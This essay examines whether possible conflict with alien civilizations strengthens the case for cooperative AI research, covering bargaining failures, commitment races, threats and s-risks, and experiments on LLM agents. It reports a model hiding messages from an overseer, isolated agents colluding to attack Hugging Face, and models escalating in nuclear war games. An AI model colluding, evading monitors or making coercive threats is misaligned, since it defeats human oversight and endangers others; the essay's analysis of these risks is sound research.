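# Conflict with alien civilizations as a reason for cooperative AI research

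## Cooperative AI research and the question about first contact

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems, and the people and organizations they act for, can reach and keep agreements that benefit all of them. Topics include negotiation between software agents, ways for one agent to check another's promises, and the conditions under which agents fight over disputes they could have settled. Most supporters justify the work by what may happen on Earth in the coming years and decades, as people hand more decisions to AI systems that deal with one another. Some people concerned with the very long-term future add a second reason. Civilizations that arose independently may one day spread through space and meet, AI systems may run them, and a war between them could destroy far more than any war on Earth. The question is whether this second reason should change how much cooperative AI research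 people do, or which projects they do first.

### What the field studies

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defined the field as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It sorted the abilities this takes into four groups and illustrated them with self-driving cars. A car needs understanding, for instance of whether a pedestrian staring at a phone has noticed it. It needs communication to warn the cars behind of debris on the road. It needs commitment because a driver may open a gap for a car crossing several lanes only if that car won't stay in the gap. Drivers as a group also do better with good institutions, such as a well-set congestion charge.

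The better-known field of AI alignment tries to make an AI system want what its human principal intends, which Dafoe and colleagues call a "vertical" problem. Cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" problems, in which several principals have their own preferences and the researcher takes those preferences as given. Solving alignment does not guarantee cooperation, because two AI systems could each serve their own government faithfully and still lead both governments into a war that neither wanted.

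This kind of work cannot help in conflicts where one side's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess, because the players have nothing to agree on. Dafoe and colleagues think such situations are rare outside games, but that machine learning has dwelt on them anyway. By their rough count, 10–15% of the citations of multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers are to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. Trust, deception and commitment become problems in the wide range of situations between pure conflict and full agreement. Game theorists call these situations mixed-motive, because the parties share an interest in avoiding disaster but disagree about who gets what.

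### Where it came from

Two groups wrote the founding documents of cooperative AI research, for somewhat different reasons. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to reduce risks of astronomical suffering, published a research agenda in January 2020. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out questions about how to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among transformative AI systems, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton expects such systems to differ from human negotiators in their ability to make credible commitments, to modify themselves or build successors, and to model the other side. The losses from failed bargaining may also grow enormously as the parties become more powerful.

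Dafoe and colleagues, all but one of them at the AI company DeepMind, came mostly from multi-agent machine learning. They wrote a first draft in August 2019 and prepared the December 2020 version for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In May 2021 Dafoe and five co-authors followed it with a commentary in *Nature*, *Cooperative AI*, urging scientists to reconceive AI as "deeply social". They also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that a Swiss nonprofit backed with $15 million. The nonprofit described its purpose as improving the quality of life of future generations. Clifton and Dafoe are trustees of the Foundation.

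The case for cooperative AI research in these documents does not depend on other civilizations. Dafoe and colleagues took their examples from traffic and pandemic preparedness, and Clifton wrote about states, AI laboratories and the systems they may build. The Cooperative AI Foundation looks for improvements over the next 10–20 years "or longer".

### Why rational parties end up in conflict

A bargaining failure is an outcome, such as war, that is worse for every party than some agreement they could have reached. Most of the theory comes from the study of war between states. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 units, each would win a war with probability one half, and fighting would cost each of them 10. War is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each state, so both would prefer any split between 40–60 and 60–40.

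The same holds in general. Let the territory be worth *d*, let the first state win with probability *p*, and let each side lose *c* by fighting. The first state prefers peace if it gets more than *pd* − *c*, and the second prefers peace if the first gets less than *pd* + *c*. These bounds are 2*c* apart, so whenever each side loses something by fighting, there is a deal that both prefer to war. The question is why they sometimes fight anyway.

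Clifton starts from three answers that the political scientist James Fearon defended in a 1995 article. The weakest is that some stakes cannot be divided. The two sides could simulate the war, or hold a lottery with the same odds, and give the whole territory to the winner, so that both avoid the losses of fighting. The remaining two answers are private information and the inability to commit.

Private information can cause war when it leads the parties to disagree about their chances of winning. If each state believes that it would win with probability 0.7, each values war at 60, and no division of 100 units gives 60 to both. At least one of them is wrong, but talking may not reveal which, because a weak state gains by pretending to be strong and the other side knows this. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies the same model to conflict between AI systems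 and humans. Goldstein expects this problem to be severe there because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides may interpret the same evidence differently.

States that agree on the odds of winning can still go to war if they can't credibly commit, that is, bind their future conduct in a way others can verify or have good reason to believe. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and one is growing, so that next year it would win a war with probability 0.8. After losses from fighting, war next year would be worth 70 to the growing state, so its rival could get at most 30 from a later settlement. War today is worth 40 to the rival. The rival therefore attacks now, unless the growing state can bind itself not to reopen the bargain once it is stronger. Goldstein expects this problem with AI too, because AI capabilities may grow fast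 and in jumps.

In these cases a greater ability to commit would help. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In Clifton's version, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Better information would not help here, since both players already know everything about the game. But if one player can commit to cooperating if and only if the other does, the other will lose 1 by cooperating or 2 by defecting, so it cooperates.

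A third cause of conflict is that the parties *can* bind themselves but do it too early. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other, and one who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both throw out the wheel at the same moment, they crash. Clifton worries about "commitment races", in which AI systems or their human overseers hurry to make such commitments to improve their bargaining position.

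### Two demands for 60

Take two AIs, A and B, that must divide 100 units. If they fail to agree they fight, and each ends up with 20. Each AI builds a successor to bargain in its place, and can build it either to be flexible or to refuse any share below 60. Each has to choose before it can verify what the other has built. Two flexible successors split the 100 evenly. A flexible successor that meets a demand for 60 accepts 40, since 40 is better than 20. The payoffs, with A's first, are then:

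| | B's successor is flexible | B's successor demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A's successor is flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A's successor demands 60 | 60, 40 | 20, 20 |

A demand for 60 gets more than flexibility if the other side is flexible (60 against 50) and less if the other side has made the same demand (20 against 40). Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B's successor demands 60. On average, the demand is worth 60 − 40*q* to A and flexibility is worth 50 − 10*q*, which are equal at *q* = 1/3. An AI that puts the probability below 1/3 will build the demand into its successor. If both do so, the demands add up to 120, the successors fight, and 60 of the 100 units are lost.

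Neither AI has lied or miscalculated its payoffs. Once both demands are known, A and B would each prefer an even split, or even to take 40 and give the other 60, but their successors cannot accept either division. The problem remains even when both AIs are appropriately cautious. If each makes the demand one time in three, a rate at which neither could do better by changing its strategy, their demands still conflict in one case out of nine.

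Small changes to the set-up would prevent the fight. If A could inspect B's successor first and saw that it demanded 60, A would keep its own successor flexible and take 40. If both could build successors that demand 60 but accept 50 from a counterpart with the same demand, they would split evenly. Both changes have to be in place before the successors are built, and more transparency does not always help. Clifton points out that it can also make hard commitments more attractive, since a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver cannot see it happen.

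So the power to commit prevents one kind of bargaining failure but causes another. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that commitment serves threats as well as promises, but they think that cooperative skill will do more good than harm if it spreads widely. One of their arguments is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everybody makes them, as two chess players who both train end up about level, while gains in cooperative skill add up. The two demands for 60 are a hard case for this argument, because both AIs gained the same power to bind themselves and the result was a fight. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the argument works best for abilities that transfer wealth without destroying any.

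### Threats and s-risks

The Center on Long-Term Risk came to study bargaining out of a concern with suffering. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, and the Center's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts these risks by cause: suffering may be a by-product of a large project, as the suffering in factory farms is a by-product of producing cheap meat; somebody may inflict it on purpose; or it may arise with no agent behind it, as it does among wild animals. Suffering-focused views in ethics give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. On some of these views, enough good can still outweigh suffering, while on others no amount of good can outweigh the worst kinds. The Center concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, but argues for working on them partly because few people do.

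A party can threaten to cause suffering unless an opponent who cares about suffering gives in, and the threat works better if the party has bound itself to carry it out. If bargaining then fails, as it did between the two successors, the party carries out the threat, which could result in an s-risk if the party has enough resources.

### The first-contact argument

An expanding civilization is one that spreads through space and takes control of the resources it reaches, and first contact is the first encounter between two such civilizations of independent origin. The first-contact argument holds that possible conflict at that encounter is a reason to do cooperative AI research now. In its simplest form it goes:

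1. A civilization from Earth may expand through space, with AI systems making its main decisions, and may meet another expanding civilization.
2. The two would have resources to divide and no authority above them, so they could fall into the bargaining failures that trap states, with far more to lose.
3. How the civilization from Earth bargains may depend on commitments and habits that people build into AI systems early on.
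4. Research done now can improve those commitments and habits.

The example of two demands for 60 fits this situation rather well, because civilizations that have never met cannot check each other's commitments before making their own. Each may have settled its bargaining policy long before it learns the other exists.

The third step depends on lock-in, a state in which early choices about values, institutions or commitments become practically irreversible. Dafoe and colleagues use a modest version of this idea to argue for starting early. They say cooperation relies on established norms, precedents and protocols, and they do not want society to get stuck with poor ones as AI systems spread. The first-contact argument works only if early choices last far longer and through much greater changes.

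### What an extra reason could change

Someone could accept all four steps and still have no reason to act differently, because the near-term reasons for cooperative AI research may already justify everything the first-contact argument recommends. Those reasons concern AI systems interacting on Earth in the coming years and decades. The first-contact argument matters if it changes a decision, and there are three decisions it might change.

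The possibility of first contact most obviously affects how much priority cooperative AI research gets in total. A donor comparing it with another cause might judge, on near-term reasons alone, that a dollar does 20% less good in cooperative AI. If first contact adds 30% to the value of cooperative AI, the field moves slightly ahead (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). If it adds 5%, the donor still gives to the other cause.

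The argument from first contact could also change how projects rank within the field, which depends less on how much value it adds than on how unevenly it adds it. At the Foundation's summer school in August 2026, its research director Lewis Hammond named the detection of collusion between AI agents as a promising area, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026). Caspar Oesterheld of Redwood Research spoke about how agents can settle on a good outcome when several are stable, and about interventions that would help whichever outcome they chose. As an invented example, suppose work on collusion scores 10 on near-term reasons and zero on first contact, while work on incompatible demands scores 6 on near-term reasons. The second project overtakes the first if its bearing on first contact is worth more than 4. If first contact instead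 added 30% to the value of every project, the ranking would stay the same, even if the argument brought in more funding.

The third possible effect is on who supports the research. A suffering-focused donor may think that governments and companies will deal with the nearer dangers for their own reasons, and may pay for the work only because of what could happen later. One of the Foundation's tests for a project is whether the work is likely to be done anyway, and a new supporter adds most to work that would not otherwise be done. The argument could also drive supporters away. A machine-learning researcher or civil servant who came to the field because of trading agents and self-driving cars might trust the field less on hearing that aliens are among the reasons for it.

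## The view that risks on Earth are reason enough

Perhaps the first-contact argument is unnecessary because AI agents on Earth are already reason enough to study cooperation. Whatever helps those agents cooperate should also help if a civilization from Earth ever meets another one. A funder who believes this can ignore aliens when deciding how much cooperative AI research to pay for, which projects to choose and what to tell recruits.

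In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) catalogued the dangers on Earth. They looked for mechanisms that they could illustrate with real events or experiments on a smaller scale than human extinction. Groups of AI agents are still fairly rare, they say, but some already trade million-dollar assets or recommend actions to battlefield commanders. They expect many more, because an agent that acts on its own has an advantage over one that waits for a human. Yet developers test AI systems mostly in isolation.

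### Three ways for groups of agents to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to act together. This can happen when they follow different conventions, even if either convention would work if everyone followed it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian rule that they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

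Conflict arises between agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else, so it covers overfishing as well as war. AI can cause such conflict by making selfish acts easier. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user decide later. Few people would bother to do this by phone, but if everyone's assistant did it, nobody could get a table. Shared resources pose the same problem. Hammond and colleagues cite tests of 15 language models that had to manage resources such as a fishing lake or a common pasture. Even the best of these models, which date from 2024 or earlier, kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

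Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. Many German petrol stations began to use pricing algorithms in 2017, and a study cited by Hammond and colleagues found that margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations. Algorithms that adjust to each other's prices can learn that keeping prices high is profitable, even without being told to collude. Language models may be able to collude more directly. In one experiment, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to a second model 26% of the time while an equally capable overseer monitored them. This matters for AI safety because several plans for controlling advanced AI rely on one system checking another.

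Some cooperative AI research, such as work on collusion, aims to make certain kinds of cooperation between agents harder, or at least easier to spot.

### How present agents behave

Recent experiments have had mixed results. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain with each other over a supply contract. Only the buyer knew how much demand there was for the product. The two sides took turns proposing a quantity and a payment, and the gains from a deal shrank with each round of delay. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations. Leaving aside the cost of delay, they captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain.

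These results should reassure anyone who expects AI agents to be hopeless at bargaining. The main loss came from haggling, which took the agents 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideal players in game theory. The delay lost them 21–34% of the possible gain, depending on how patient the parties were. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the mid-tier models and none for the best.

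But this was a mild test, because neither agent could attack the other or bind itself to a demand in advance. The worst outcome was a lost sale or a bad contract. One result does point toward the trouble with early commitments. Each agent's instructions stated how patient it was, and among the factors that Liang and Xu varied, these settings explained 90% of the differences in who got what. A company can therefore gain by choosing its agent's stance before the talks begin, much as the two AIs in the earlier example chose theirs by building successors that demanded 60. The best stance varied with the model and with whether it was buying or selling.

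Agents do worse when each can gain by letting others make the sacrifices. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) studies Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three such games, with groups of up to hundreds of agents. In the public goods game, for example, players pay into a common fund that benefits everyone equally, so each does best by paying nothing while the others pay. In all three games, the group's welfare collapsed as the share of selfish agents grew, at a rate that depended on the model. Gemini's strategies for sharing a common resource worked in small groups but failed badly in large ones, so testing only small groups would have misled a developer. When agents could copy whichever strategies had earned the most, large groups tended to end up with poor results for all.

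The most alarming results come from a war game in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and privately chose an actual one, which could be different. The actions formed a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given rung or higher.

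| Model | Nuclear alerts or posturing | Tactical nuclear strike | Threat of strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to mimic accidents, and this caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

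Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Conflicts also sped up when both sides found each other credible, which is a problem for the hope that credible commitments will keep the peace.

I would not read these percentages as forecasts, and defence ministries should not either. Each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, and newer models have since replaced all three. Every game also ended with a winner and a loser, which may have discouraged concessions. Language models may play a leader in a nuclear crisis the way they would write one in a thriller. The results do show that models can reason fluently about an opponent without ever offering it anything.

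In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, many OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings the next month. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the agents' behavior was collusion. The incident is a strong reason to study how agents coordinate and how to stop them, but it is a weak guide to how rivals will bargain, because the agents came from one developer and had no dispute to settle.

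### Why abler systems may not solve the problem

For miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues accept a version of the view that these are early problems of a new technology, and that smarter AI systems will learn to cooperate because cooperation benefits them. Agents with the same goal have no reason to lie to each other, so one can announce what it will do and the others can follow. Better communication should therefore solve most of these problems, except where there's no time or channel for it.

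They don't think the same holds for conflict, because the obstacle there is what the agents want. A buyer's agent that reasons better will also be better at hiding how much the buyer would pay. AI systems that solve today's human conflicts might also have harder conflicts with each other, just as adults can stop children from fighting but still fight each other.

Experiments partly support this view. According to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models that reason at length before acting cooperated less in public goods games. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation, and that capable models can fail even when they would lose nothing by coordinating. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, though, more capable models made better deals and fewer mistakes. The results probably differ because a buyer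 and a seller both lose if they don't agree, whereas a player in a public goods game gains by letting others contribute. Greater ability helps an agent see its own interest, but whether that helps the group depends on the game.

Researchers can change the rules under which AI agents interact, which is a large part of the case for funding their work. *CoopEval* (2026) compares several ways of sustaining cooperation among language models, including repeated play, reputation and contracts. Some models, including GPT-5.2, often defected in the first round of certain games even when they knew they would play again. Yet one well-designed proposal was often enough to get all the agents to cooperate, especially when they could sign contracts. Contracts didn't work everywhere (most models still had trouble with a game about trust), but further research can clearly build on these results.

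In a 2021 overview of its work on multi-agent systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk gave reasons not to leave this research to future AI assistants, which may be better at it than humans are. If developers fail to align early systems with human intentions, there may never be trustworthy assistants to do the research. Competition may also push developers straight to very capable systems, or put those systems in situations that move too fast for anyone to work out how to cooperate. These dangers all arise on Earth, so they are reasons to start now whatever one thinks about aliens.

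### Valuable to everybody

In the same overview, the Center makes the bolder claim that making powerful AI systems more cooperative is "robustly valuable for everybody interested in shaping the long-run future". The Center cares most about preventing astronomical suffering, but here it is telling people with quite different values that they should want the same research.

The Center argues that conflict is bad for almost any long-term goal. A war between AI systems could wipe out humanity, make other catastrophes more likely, or waste so many resources that civilization falls far short of its potential. Even someone who gives suffering no special weight, or no weight at all, has reason to avoid these outcomes. The Center concedes, though, that the work is "more clearly important" on suffering-focused views than on other views about the long-term future.

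If the claim is right, the benefit at first contact seems to require no extra work. People will do the research to protect trade, peace and human control on Earth, without having to estimate how likely contact is. The research will make AI systems more cooperative, and if those systems or their descendants ever meet another civilization, they will be more cooperative then too.

For example, one cause of conflict the Center describes is that AI systems might come to value harming others for its own sake, as some humans seem to. The Center suggests that certain kinds of competitive training could produce such spite, because an agent known to enjoy punishing its rivals is hard to bully. A developer already has good reason to prevent this, since a spiteful negotiator is a danger to the developer's own customers. An AI system that doesn't want to hurt a rival company's agents probably wouldn't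 want to hurt aliens either.

The "probably" matters because the Center argues from what conflict would do to civilization on Earth, and it is a further step to say that good behaviour learned here would last until first contact and apply there. If it does, harmful lessons could last as well. For example, research that made AI systems better at committing themselves might also make them better at threats.

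### Suspicious convergence

There is a more general reason to be wary. Effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, call it "suspicious convergence" when the best way to reach one goal also turns out to be the best way to reach a very different one. The best hospital for hip replacements is probably a good place to give birth, but it would be odd if it were also the best in the country for births. Past a certain point, getting better at one tends to take money and attention away from the other. Even without such trade-offs, there are many good hospitals, and one of the others is likely to be better for births.

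The best research for AI agents on Earth is probably not the best research for first contact. Agents on Earth deal with each other repeatedly, under human courts and overseers, whereas two civilizations that have just met would have no court above them and no history with each other. Work on reputation, for instance, may be very useful in online markets but would probably help less in first contact, because neither side would have a record of the other's behavior.

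The objection also raises a question about motives. Somebody who already likes cooperative AI research may hear about first contact and simply add it to their reasons for doing the same work. Somebody who came to the field because of the far future may exaggerate how useful their favourite projects are today, since that makes it easier to recruit allies. A fair test is whether the new reason ever changes which projects they recommend. If it never does, they probably haven't thought about it very hard. They may still be right, but the fact that both reasons lead them to the same projects is weak evidence for those projects.

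Still, the Center claimed only that cooperative AI is valuable to everybody, not that it is the best thing for everybody to fund, and it's much less surprising for one activity to be good for two purposes than to be the best for both. The same theory of bargaining applies to states, to companies' agents and, as far as anyone can tell, to civilizations. Goldstein, writing about war between AI systems and humans, notes that enemies sometimes keep a war limited because both recognize an obvious line, such as sparing each other's cities. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, so there may be no line that both sides would see. Two civilizations of independent origin could easily have the same problem, so research on how very different agents find common limits would bear on both cases.

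A defender of the near-term view can accept the objection and reply that it casts doubt only on which projects should come first. The field as a whole still benefits Earth and helps at first contact, even if the most useful project for one isn't the most useful for the other.

The order matters only if a funder can't afford both projects, since funding both brings the whole benefit. Take again the invented scores of 10 for work on collusion and 6 for work on incompatible demands, and let *x* be what the second project would add at first contact. A funder who can afford only one, and who looks only at Earth, will choose collusion. If *x* is greater than 4, that choice is a mistake, and its benefit is *x* − 4 lower than the other project's would have been.

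This means that help at first contact requires no sacrifice only when it results from research people would choose for the sake of Earth. Any further help means giving up near-term value, here 4 points, and justifying that loss requires an argument that *x* is large. In practice, budgets are limited and funders choose research for near-term reasons. For example, in June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation sought work on large networks of interacting agents in its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*.

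The reply also concedes slightly too little when it says that only the order is in doubt. A large benefit at first contact, even as a side benefit, could still lead a donor to choose cooperative AI research over another cause. But the donor then has to count the other cause's side benefits as well. Alignment research, for example, would presumably also matter at first contact, since a civilization that has lost control of its AI systems can't decide how they treat other civilizations. The difference between the two side benefits should guide the donor's choice, and it may be much smaller than either benefit.

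## The view that conflict between civilizations adds weight

Some people think that what cooperative AI research could do at first contact is valuable enough to affect funding now. The short version of the first-contact argument given earlier packs several claims into each step, and someone could accept some of them and reject others. Separated out, there are five premises:

1. A civilization from Earth will expand through space and meet another expanding civilization.
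2. Some of these meetings will go badly through bargaining failure.
3. The losses would be astronomical, above all if one side threatens to cause suffering and then does so.
4. Work done now will still influence the civilization from Earth when the meeting happens.
5. What makes AI systems better at bargaining on Earth will also make civilizations better at bargaining with each other.

Anyone who firmly rejects one of these five claims can ignore the other four. For example, if the influence of cooperative AI research disappears long before civilizations go to war, those wars add nothing to the case for the research, however terrible they are.

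### Who has defended which premise

The premises come from different writers, most of whom were working on other questions. The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known case for the first. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* (Hanson et al., 2021) models civilizations that expand and fill the space around them, and estimates how long it will be until humanity meets or sees one. The second premise relies on the theory of war that Clifton and Goldstein apply to AI systems on Earth. The theory doesn't depend on where the parties come from, but applying it to civilizations still requires showing that two of them would meet under the conditions it describes.

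The Center on Long-Term Risk has done the most to support the third premise. For the fourth, it argues that advanced AI could bring about lock-in because an AI with a goal has reason to make sure that its successors share the goal. The Center makes this argument about s-risks in general, though, and a bargaining habit may not last as well as a goal.

Nobody seems to have published a defence of the whole chain of reasoning. Lukas Finnveden, who writes about how AI could affect the long-term future, comes closest. His *Implications of ECL* considers how people could make AI from Earth treat alien civilizations better, including "aliens that we physically meet in space", and describes this as a special kind of cooperative AI work. His *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* suggests keeping spite out of an AI's values and preventing bad early decisions,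 such as those an AI might make in a commitment race. It stresses early decisions because people today can influence them more easily than later ones. *Project Ideas* (2024), his list of research projects for the research organization Forethought, names aliens, humans and other AI systems as parties that would gain if AI were better to deal with.

Finnveden doesn't go as far as the first-contact argument. He doesn't estimate how important such work is to begin with, and he mostly has in mind AI that has escaped human control. It isn't obvious why people should care whether that AI avoids a war with aliens, since neither side necessarily shares human values. One of his answers is that some aliens, possibly few, would have values much like ours. The other is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), Caspar Oesterheld's idea about acausal interaction, in which agents take account of each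 other's decisions without causal contact. In a large enough universe, somebody far away probably faces a choice like ours. If we choose to benefit civilizations with other values, that is some evidence that distant decision-makers will do the same, including some who will benefit ours.

Finnveden tries to estimate how much difference ECL makes. He guesses that, without it, he would care 18% as much about a benefit to a random civilization's values as about the same benefit to his own. He also guesses that his choices are a third as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share them. His formula then multiplies the 18% by 1 + (0.82 ÷ 0.18) × ⅓, or about 2.5, which raises it to about 45%. He calls these inputs terrible and settles on a range of 1.5 to 10 for the multiplier. The multiplier only scales a baseline importance, which he does not estimate. Still, it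 suggests that people who accept ECL should give more weight to the other side's losses in a war between civilizations, and so see the stakes as higher.

### Humans, aliens and the cost of meeting

Brian Tomasik, an early writer on s-risks, considered aliens while asking whether people who want to reduce suffering should want humanity to settle space at all. His essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* was published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2011 and revised until 2019. He put the probability that settlement would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. This estimate ignores happiness, which he grants that settlement might also increase. Settlers could spread wild animals to other planets, run simulations that contain suffering minds, or rely on computer programs that themselves suffer. They could also draw far more energy from stars than life on planets does, which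 would increase total suffering unless suffering were very rare among the minds this energy supported.

If humanity stays at home, however, aliens may settle the same space and cause more suffering than humans would. Tomasik supposes that a settlement guided by human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering and an alien one 1 unit. If *P* is the probability that aliens come when humans don't, staying home causes *P* units on average, so settlement is better if *P* is above 0.5. But humans might lose control to a rogue AI or to other forces that would cause as much suffering as aliens. If the chance of this is one half, settlement from Earth causes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 units on average, so *P* must be above 0.75 for settlement to be better. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that aliens would come.

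The result depends heavily on how much suffering a rogue AI would cause. When Tomasik assumes that aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to one, the threshold for *P* falls to 0.5 if rogue AIs cause no suffering. By the same formula, it rises to 0.875 if they cause 3 units of suffering.

This calculation compares two possible owners of the same region but leaves out what happens if both want it. Tomasik remarks that more agents competing for the region "might lead to dangerous outcomes", then sets the point aside. Let *c* be the average suffering from conflict when a civilization from Earth expands into a region that aliens also reach. In the version with the 0.75 threshold, the expected suffering from settlement rises to 0.75 + *Pc*, so settlement is better than staying home only if *P*(1 − *c*) is above 0.75. If *c* is 0.1, *P* must be above 0.83. If *c* is 0.25 or more, settlement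 is never better, even if aliens are certain to come.

Cooperative AI research could reduce *c*, which would be worth doing whether or not settlement is a good idea, because Tomasik expects that somebody will settle space anyway. He advises suffering reducers to bargain with people who want to settle space, accepting their plans in return for safeguards against suffering. Making contact with aliens less violent fits that advice well, since would-be settlers don't want a war either.

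Meeting aliens could also do some good. Tomasik thinks that any two civilizations can gain from trade if each values extra control less the more it already has, and that humans might persuade aliens to treat simulated minds better. Bargaining failure would waste these opportunities, and it might also cause suffering outside the fighting itself. Tomasik points out that AI systems at war could simulate their battles in detail, perhaps including minds that suffer. The Center adds that a civilization might simulate the evolution of alien life, including generations of suffering animals, to predict how its neighbours will behave.

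### Threats as a route to s-risks

Tomasik's list of possible sources of suffering consists mostly of by-products and contains no threats. By contrast, when the Center introduced Clifton's research agenda, it suggested that strategic threats against altruistic values might be among the largest sources of expected suffering (suffering weighted by its probability).

The case for this works largely by elimination. Most goals an AI could have give it no reason to make anyone suffer on purpose, so deliberate suffering on a vast scale needs a special explanation. Besides spite, the Center suggests that an AI might pick up vengefulness from human writing, or that a mistake in teaching it to care about suffering might make it want more suffering. A similar mistake happened at OpenAI, where a bug led a language model to maximize the outputs that people rated badly instead of minimizing them. In each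 of these cases, something has gone wrong with the AI's values. Threats don't require that, because an AI that is indifferent to suffering can still threaten to cause it in order to pressure someone who cares.

Suppose, for illustration, that one civilization cares about suffering and another doesn't. The indifferent one demands resources worth 30 to the other, and threatens to cause suffering that the other would count as a loss of 100. If the target thinks the threat has more than a 30% chance of being real, it does better to give in. To remove the incentive to threaten it, the target may adopt a policy of never giving in. But the threatener may have committed to carrying out its threats before it learned of this policy. Then the suffering happens and the threatener gets nothing. As with the two demands for 60, each side made a sensible commitment too early, but here the result is torture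 instead of a lost share of territory.

So the more an altruistic civilization cares about others, the better a target it is. This is uncomfortable for suffering-focused people, who would otherwise have good reason to spread concern for suffering as widely as they can.

Threats would not necessarily cause most of the suffering in the future. If a civilization spanning galaxies used even a tiny share of its computing power for programs that suffer, the total could exceed the suffering produced by any threat, even if no bargaining failed. The Center also notes that AI systems have an incentive to avoid carrying out threats, since doing so leaves everyone worse off. AI systems on Earth could threaten each other as well, but preventing those threats is already among the near-term reasons for cooperative AI research. The first-contact argument therefore adds only the prevention of threats between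 civilizations.

### What the aliens want

Whether such threats would work depends on what each side cares about. In *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, Jim Buhler argues that alien values are worth studying. Based on Hanson's model and a later replication by Tristan Cook, he accepts that humanity should expect to meet other civilizations run by AI if it expands. He then asks whether humanity's AI and an alien AI would fight or reach a "values handshake", an agreement to pursue some mixture of both sides' goals. He leaves the question open because he thinks the answer depends heavily on what the aliens value, and he writes that, as far as he knows, "absolutely no one is working on it".

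His example is that a conflict causing a lot of suffering is relatively unlikely if the aliens care about suffering more than Earth's AI does. This seems too quick, because aliens who care deeply about suffering would avoid causing it but would also be the natural target for threats from an AI that cares less. Most of the danger is in this mixed case. Two civilizations that both care would be safer, and so would two that don't care at all, at least from threats of this kind.

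In the series of posts *What values will control the Future?*, Buhler (2023) also suggests that space will tend to fill with civilizations whose values favour expansion, and that concern for suffering may be a handicap in that competition. If this is true of both Earth's successors and the aliens, threats to cause suffering would have little influence on either. The by-products on Tomasik's list would be a bigger worry, because nobody in charge would mind them. Buhler's work might therefore weaken the argument that threats make cooperative AI research urgent, even though he shares the concern about conflict.

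He thinks the topic is tractable, since guessing aliens' values is no harder than modelling how they spread, and biologists already study how aliens might evolve. A reader objected in the comments that the question has no practical importance, because a superintelligence descended from human work will be much better than we are at inferring what aliens value. This is a good reason not to hurry with research that the superintelligence could do for itself. The objection is weaker against work on the commitments and dispositions that AI systems acquire before they think about aliens, because it may be too late to change these afterwards. Finnveden is interested in early decisions for the same reason.

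Other writing on aliens and the long-term future has mostly addressed different questions. In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), Maxime Riché compares how much good different spacefaring civilizations would do. He suggests that people concerned with the long-term future might shift from ensuring that humanity survives to ensuring that any civilization it sends into space has well-aligned AI. Like Tomasik's calculation, this concerns who should hold the resources of space, which has no direct bearing on how civilizations should bargain.

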